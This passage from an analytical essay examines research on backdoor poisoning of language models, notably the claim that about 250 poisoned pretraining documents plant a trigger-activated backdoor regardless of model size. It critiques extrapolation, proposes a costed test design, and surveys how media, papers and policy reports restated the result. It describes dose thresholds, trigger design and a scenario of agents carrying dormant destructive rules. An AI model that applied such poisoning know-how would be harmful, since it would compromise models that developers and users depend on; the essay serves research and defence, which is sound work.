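where n is the number of poisoned documents and T is the number that gives 50%. If T is 250, then 200 documents give an ASR of 10% and 300 give 86%. Someone who misjudges the threshold by a fifth could therefore predict a working attack and see almost nothing. It is safer to predict the threshold count itself, which can change gradually even when the ASR at a fixed dose does not.

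A good forecast of loss can't replace a forecast of the backdoor either. In the 13B runs, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if learning the backdoor changed the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss would change by only 0.000016. A 1% error in predicting a loss of 2 is more than a thousand times as large. In the *SilentCall* runs, for example, the losses were nearly equal but the ASRs were very different.

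Performance on ordinary tasks is hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance follows from pretraining loss. They found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A backdoor is probably no more predictable than an ordinary task, so the smooth scaling of loss gives little reason for confidence that 250 poisoned documents would suffice at frontier scale.

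### A minimum test of a claimed constant

A convincing test would measure the threshold precisely in small models, predict it for a much larger model, and only then train the larger model. The following design would do this for dense models.

The small models would have 300 million, 700 million, 1.5 billion, 3.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The three smallest would also be trained on 200 tokens per parameter, to separate the effect of data from the effect of size. Each of these eight combinations of size and data would get five doses about 25% apart, such as 100, 125, 160, 200 and 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor, with three seeds per dose, for a total of 120 runs. The researchers would tune the learning rate and batch size for each model size and publish both.

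At least three behaviours are necessary, because the threshold varies so much between them. Two could be easy ones, such as gibberish and a switch of language, and the third should appear only after post-training. A rough search with the 300-million-parameter model would show which doses to use for each. All three could share the same runs, with a separate trigger for each, because the poison is a tiny part of the data. Backdoors in one model might interfere with each other, but a few low-compute runs with a single backdoor would show whether they do.

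The researchers would then publish their measure of success and a predicted threshold for each behaviour at 70 billion parameters. They would train two models of that size, one with 1.6 times the predicted number of poisoned documents and one with the predicted number divided by 1.6. If the threshold is constant, the higher dose should work and the lower one should fail. That result would put the exponent between 8 and 70 billion parameters within about ±0.22. If the exponent were 0.30, the threshold would almost double over that range and the higher dose would fail.

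The table estimates the cost, using six operations per parameter per token.

| Part of the test | Runs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 120 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 70-billion-parameter models | 2 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 122 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| For comparison, the original experiment | 72 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The test would take between five and six times as much compute as the original experiment, but only about 0.3% of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Assuming one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the test would take about 950,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $2 million. Most universities couldn't afford this, but a large AI company or a government institute easily could.

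The design has only one run per dose at 70 billion parameters, so an unexpected result could be due to chance, and each repeat would add 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The grid also leaves out large models with 200 tokens per parameter, which seems risky given the results in *Skaling*. Including the 3.5-billion-parameter model at that ratio would more than double the compute needed for the small runs. Even a success would provide little evidence about mixture-of-experts models.

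### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers could save most of the money by resuming training from public checkpoints. Pythia comes in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so researchers could use it to test the effect of model size with the data held fixed, which the four-size experiment barely did. Testing five doses with three seeds each at all eight sizes, for 6 billion tokens per run, would take about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, less than training one 13B model from scratch.

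The drawback is that the model would be trained on all the poisoned documents within one short stretch of training. Such a test could show whether larger models learn the backdoor from fewer documents, but not whether a model forgets a document during the next hundred billion tokens. The result would also depend on the learning rate at which training resumes.

Another option is to train the large model only partway. Choshen and colleagues found that up to 30% of a run is enough to predict its final loss. In the four-size experiment, the models with 500 documents began to respond after 20–25% of training. If the count rule holds, a 70-billion-parameter model with the same spacing should therefore begin to respond within the first 30% of its run. Training it that far would take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, fewer than the original experiment. This would test when the response begins, but not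 how many documents a complete run requires.

Fine-tuning an existing 70-billion-parameter model is cheaper still, but it tests a different stage of training, where the thresholds may not be the same.

Frontier developers could do the pretraining test at almost no extra cost. They already train series of smaller models to plan their large runs, and could add to each model's training data a few hundred documents that pair an invented trigger with a harmless response. They could do the same with the final model, although few companies would want to deliberately put a flaw in their own product.

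## How the result was worded and reported

Any statement about how many documents would poison a frontier model is a forecast until someone publishes the results of a test on one. Many accounts of the four-size experiment present such a forecast as a finding. Journalists and other researchers often left out the study's limits, but some of the broadest wording came from the institutions that ran it.

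### The researchers' own wording

The "near-constant" in the paper's title hedges how flat the trend is. The abstract, but not the title, gives the range over which the researchers tested it. Souly and colleagues also write in the abstract that poisoning "may be easier for large models than previously believed", which compares the new result with an old assumption.

In the discussion they compare large models with small ones instead, and drop the hedge. Attacks, they write, "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". The experiment supports the claim that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents for models up to 13 billion parameters. They infer "easier" from the growing number of places to plant text, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

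The discussion also lists three subjects for future work: whether backdoors survive post-training, how much poisoned data it takes to instil other behaviours, and how to defend against poisoning. The list does not include whether the trend continues in larger models.

Anthropic gave its post a broad headline, "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", but the text is more careful. Anthropic limits the finding to "our experimental setup" and to simple backdoors, and says in the introduction and again near the end that it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models.

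The headline could be true even if the number of poisoned documents needed rose slowly with model size, since a small number could still be enough at every size. But "any size" includes models far beyond the tested range, and replacing "of any size" with "up to 13B parameters" would have added only one word. The bold statements in the post have a similar problem. One reads "Model size does not matter for poisoning success", and the limit to "all model sizes we tested" appears only in the next sentence, so anyone who quotes just the bold text will present the result as a general law.

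The other two institutional posts are short. UK AISI gives the tested range and hedges the implications with "suggest" and "could", but expresses no doubt about larger models. OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, published its post on 9 October 2025. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal wrote it, and both worked on the paper by Souly and colleagues. They write that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume" and give the 600M and 13B models as the example, but don't mention that larger models might differ.

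### News reports and a newsletter

The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* also uses the phrase "regardless of model size", although it gives the tested range in the next paragraph. Anthropic had said in one sentence that it was an open question whether the result holds for larger models and for more harmful behaviours. The article explains the question about harmful behaviours in some detail but leaves out the one about larger models. It also reports that going from 250 to 500 documents made no difference. In the smallest model, however, the effect was much stronger with 500.

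TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* goes further and states the frontier claim as fact in its subheading, which says simple attacks "can shatter even today's most advanced LLMs". The article lists the four sizes correctly but wrongly counts Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models. Souly and colleagues used those two in separate fine-tuning experiments, for which they chose the training data. A reader could easily conclude that someone had put the gibberish backdoor into a well-known commercial model through its pretraining data. The summary also describes models that "collapse instantly", but the poisoned models wrote normal text unless the trigger was present.

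heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* is the most careful of the news reports on the experiment itself. It gives the range, attributes the claim that attacks get easier with scale to the study, and includes the condition "If the results are confirmed". Its weak point is the last paragraph, which applies the figure of 250 to Russia's "Pravda" network, a campaign to get propaganda into training data. Propaganda usually has no trigger and competes with whatever else the web contains on the same subject. The simplest explanation for a constant count, that clean text never contradicts a rare trigger, doesn't apply to it.

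The limits are missing entirely from ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a 2026 guide for businesses. It reports that "no more than 250 tampered documents" can open a backdoor in a large language model. This is correct for the four tested model sizes, and slightly more accurate than the usual "as few as 250", since the threshold lay between 100 and 250. But ITPro doesn't mention the sizes, so its figure reads as an upper limit for every model. It then quotes two of Anthropic's strongest passages on the absolute number of documents, but none of the caveats.

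AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI*, a newsletter from no later than April 2026, has the subheading "250 Documents Can Permanently Corrupt Any AI Model". The author gives the four sizes and all three doses correctly, but still concludes that someone could corrupt any model in the world "right now" by publishing documents. This can't be right even if the count rule holds at every scale, because text published today can only get into the weights of models trained later.

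The claim of permanence is also wrong, since training on clean data weakened the backdoors in the researchers' own tests. The newsletter supports the claim with the line "Training is easy. Untraining is impossible", apparently quoted as part of the announcement, but the line does not appear in Anthropic's post.

### Government and academic summaries

The most influential summary is probably the one in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which was written partly for policymakers. The update supplements the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries. Its highlights state that 250 documents can let attackers trigger "undesired model behaviours", and that some research shows such attacks need few resources "regardless of model size". Neither the highlights nor the main passage on poisoning gives the range of model sizes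 tested or mentions that the triggered behaviour was gibberish. UK AISI helped run the experiment and provided part of the update's secretariat, so these details were readily available.

Summaries like these become sources themselves. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* makes several of the update's points in the same order, including that "a few hundred malicious documents" can create backdoors. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats from generative AI, states as a key finding that poisoning depends on the absolute number of samples, not the rate. Its next sentence gives the tested range, but its summary table shortens the finding to "250 samples suffice". The review also cites the International AI Safety Report as highlighting the result, but this second reference rests on the same experiment.

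Other papers cite the rule mainly as motivation. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) write that the number of documents needed is nearly constant "regardless of the model's parameter count", without giving a range of model sizes. They fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to sort security alerts, using about 100 poisoned alerts in a dataset of 1,100. Both models learned to dismiss every malicious alert from one particular user. Karlsen and Eilertsen did not vary the number of poisoned alerts or the amount of clean data, so their result does not test the rule or depend on it.

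*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites the result more carefully, stating its limits in two sentences and fewer than 60 words. The paper analyses the "Order 66" scenario, named after a command in *Star Wars*, in which many AI agents carry a dormant destructive rule until a message activates it. The scenario needs a way to plant that rule, so easy poisoning would make it more plausible. Yet Matsuoka notes that the tested backdoor only produced gibberish, that the largest model was much smaller than frontier mixture-of-experts models, and that the result "does not by itself prove" that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

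Matsuoka's method probably helped him keep track of the tested range. Before using a source, he reduces it to a claim with fixed parts, one of which is the environment where the researchers observed the effect. He also refuses to assume that a success rate from one experiment carries over to another.

### What survived the retelling

The table compares the wordings. Its last two columns show whether each source gives the model sizes tested and whether it expresses doubt that the result extends to larger models.

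| Source | Date | Wording | Tested range given | Doubt about larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, paper | October 2025 | "a near-constant number of poison samples" | Yes, in the abstract | Not in the abstract or discussion |
| Anthropic, headline | October 2025 | "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size" | No | No |
| Anthropic, text | October 2025 | "in our experimental setup" | Yes | Yes, twice |
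| UK AISI | October 2025 | "every model we tested" | Yes | No |
| OATML post | October 2025 | "regardless of model size or training data volume" | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Late 2025 | "regardless of model size" | Yes | No, only about harmful behaviours |
| TechRadar | Late 2025 | "even today's most advanced LLMs" | Yes, with two wrong models | No |
| heise online | Late 2025 | "A Fixed Number of Poisoned Documents Suffices for an Attack" | Yes | Only "If the results are confirmed" |
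| Bengio and colleagues | November 2025 | "regardless of model size" | No | No |
| Karlsen and Eilertsen | November 2025 | "regardless of the model's parameter count" | No | No |
| AND Magazine | By April 2026 | "Permanently Corrupt Any AI Model" | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | May 2026 | "250 samples suffice" | Yes, in the text | No |
| ITPro | 2026 | "no more than 250 tampered documents" | No | No |
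| Matsuoka | August 2026 | "does not by itself prove" | Yes | Yes |

Apart from the paper itself, nine of the twelve sources give the tested range, but only Anthropic and Matsuoka specifically question whether the result extends to larger models. These are selected examples, so the counts don't show how common each wording is overall, but they do suggest that giving the range isn't enough. Most readers don't know whether 13 billion parameters is large or small, and may well take "from 600 million to 13 billion" to mean the full range of models in use.

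The researchers are partly responsible for the missing doubt. A journalist who relied on the paper's abstract and discussion, or on the UK AISI or OATML post, would not have found it. It was prominent only in Anthropic's text, whose headline suggested the opposite.

### The charge of a false universal law

The bluntest criticism came from the flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic’s Security Theater Makes Us All Less Safe*, subtitled "4 Data Points Ain't Universal Law". The blogger argues that tests of one trivial attack on four model sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, can't support a claim about all models, and that the researchers should retract the paper or at least retitle it. The blogger also predicts that people will cite "250 documents" out of context.

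The objection to extrapolating holds because the doses alone do not rule out a substantial rise or fall beyond the tested model sizes. The *Second Key Update* and ITPro show that the prediction about citations was also right.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. The blogger puts "universal constant" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in Anthropic's post or in the paper's title, abstract or discussion. Anthropic's headline is broad enough to explain the reaction, but "near-constant" is a more modest term. The supposedly buried admission that it is unclear how far the trend extends comes from Anthropic's post, whose introduction already includes a similar sentence. A fairer complaint would be that the paper's discussion has no such sentence.

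The blogger compares the study to announcing a law of gravity after testing between 5 feet 6 inches and 5 feet 8 inches. Those two figures differ by 3%, while the largest tested model has about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest. The blogger also objects that the tests covered less than 1% of real model sizes, based on an unofficial estimate of 1.7 trillion parameters for leading models. The division is correct, but scaling trends concern ratios, so a logarithmic scale is more appropriate. On that scale, the tested sizes cover nearly 40% of the distance from 600 million to 1.7 trillion parameters, which still leaves more than half untested.

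The evidence only partly supports the claim that post-training "largely eliminates these backdoors." The claim roughly fits the language-switching backdoor, but the researchers never put the 72 gibberish models through post-training. The blogger extends a result from one setup to another, which is the same kind of mistake the blogger attacks in the reports.

The suggested replacement title describes "similar poisoning thresholds across a narrow range of model sizes". It is safer than Anthropic's headline but leaves out the most important fact, that the larger models were trained on much more clean data.

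### Why the researchers published

Anthropic acknowledges that publishing the attack could help attackers. Its main argument for publishing is that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Defenders are more likely to do so after a warning. Anthropic also wants developers to design defences that work against a small, constant number of documents. UK AISI similarly wants to raise awareness and "spur others to take defensive action".

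The paper's ethics statement adds that the attacks already existed in the literature, that the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic post-training, and that they released no code or data. Withholding the data probably does little to hinder attackers, since the method is simple, but it prevents other researchers from checking the learning curves or fitting their own exponents.

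Bengio and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about who has the advantage. They cite the figure of 250 as one piece of evidence that getting around safeguards is starting to take less effort relative to building and maintaining them. The experiment can't settle this, because it measured how much poison an attack needs but not how hard the poison is to find. Moving second helps a defender only if searching the data is feasible. In a dataset of 30 trillion tokens, with documents averaging 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be one in 120 million. Random tokens might still be easy to pick out, but fluent text containing an unusual phrase would be much harder.

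The case for an early warning is still strong. A developer can't filter a training set after the model has learned from it, and a poisoned page may stay in public crawls for years. A developer who waits for proof at frontier scale could discover the problem in a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If the trend doesn't hold, the developer will have spent some money on filters and tests that are also useful against other bad data.

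But this argument doesn't require the broad headline. Tests at these sizes already show that adding clean data in the usual proportion doesn't reliably protect a model, which is enough reason to stop relying on dilution. An exaggerated warning also gives sceptical security staff a reason to dismiss the whole study, as the flyingpenguin post illustrates.

### Three accurate ways to state the claim

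For the experiment itself, a sentence needs the sizes, the behaviour and the stage of training:

> In dense language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, but 100 did not. Both results were measured before post-training.

An extrapolation should begin with the assumption it depends on, so that nobody can quote the number without it. This one uses the steepest rise that the tested doses allow:

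> If the trend across those sizes continues as a single power law, fewer than about 1,000 poisoned documents would be enough to install the same backdoor in a trillion-parameter dense model trained the same way.

The claim that worries people most concerns harmful behaviour in real products, and so far it is a conjecture:

> A few hundred poisoned documents might be enough to give a frontier model a harmful backdoor that survives post-training, but no published experiment has tested this.
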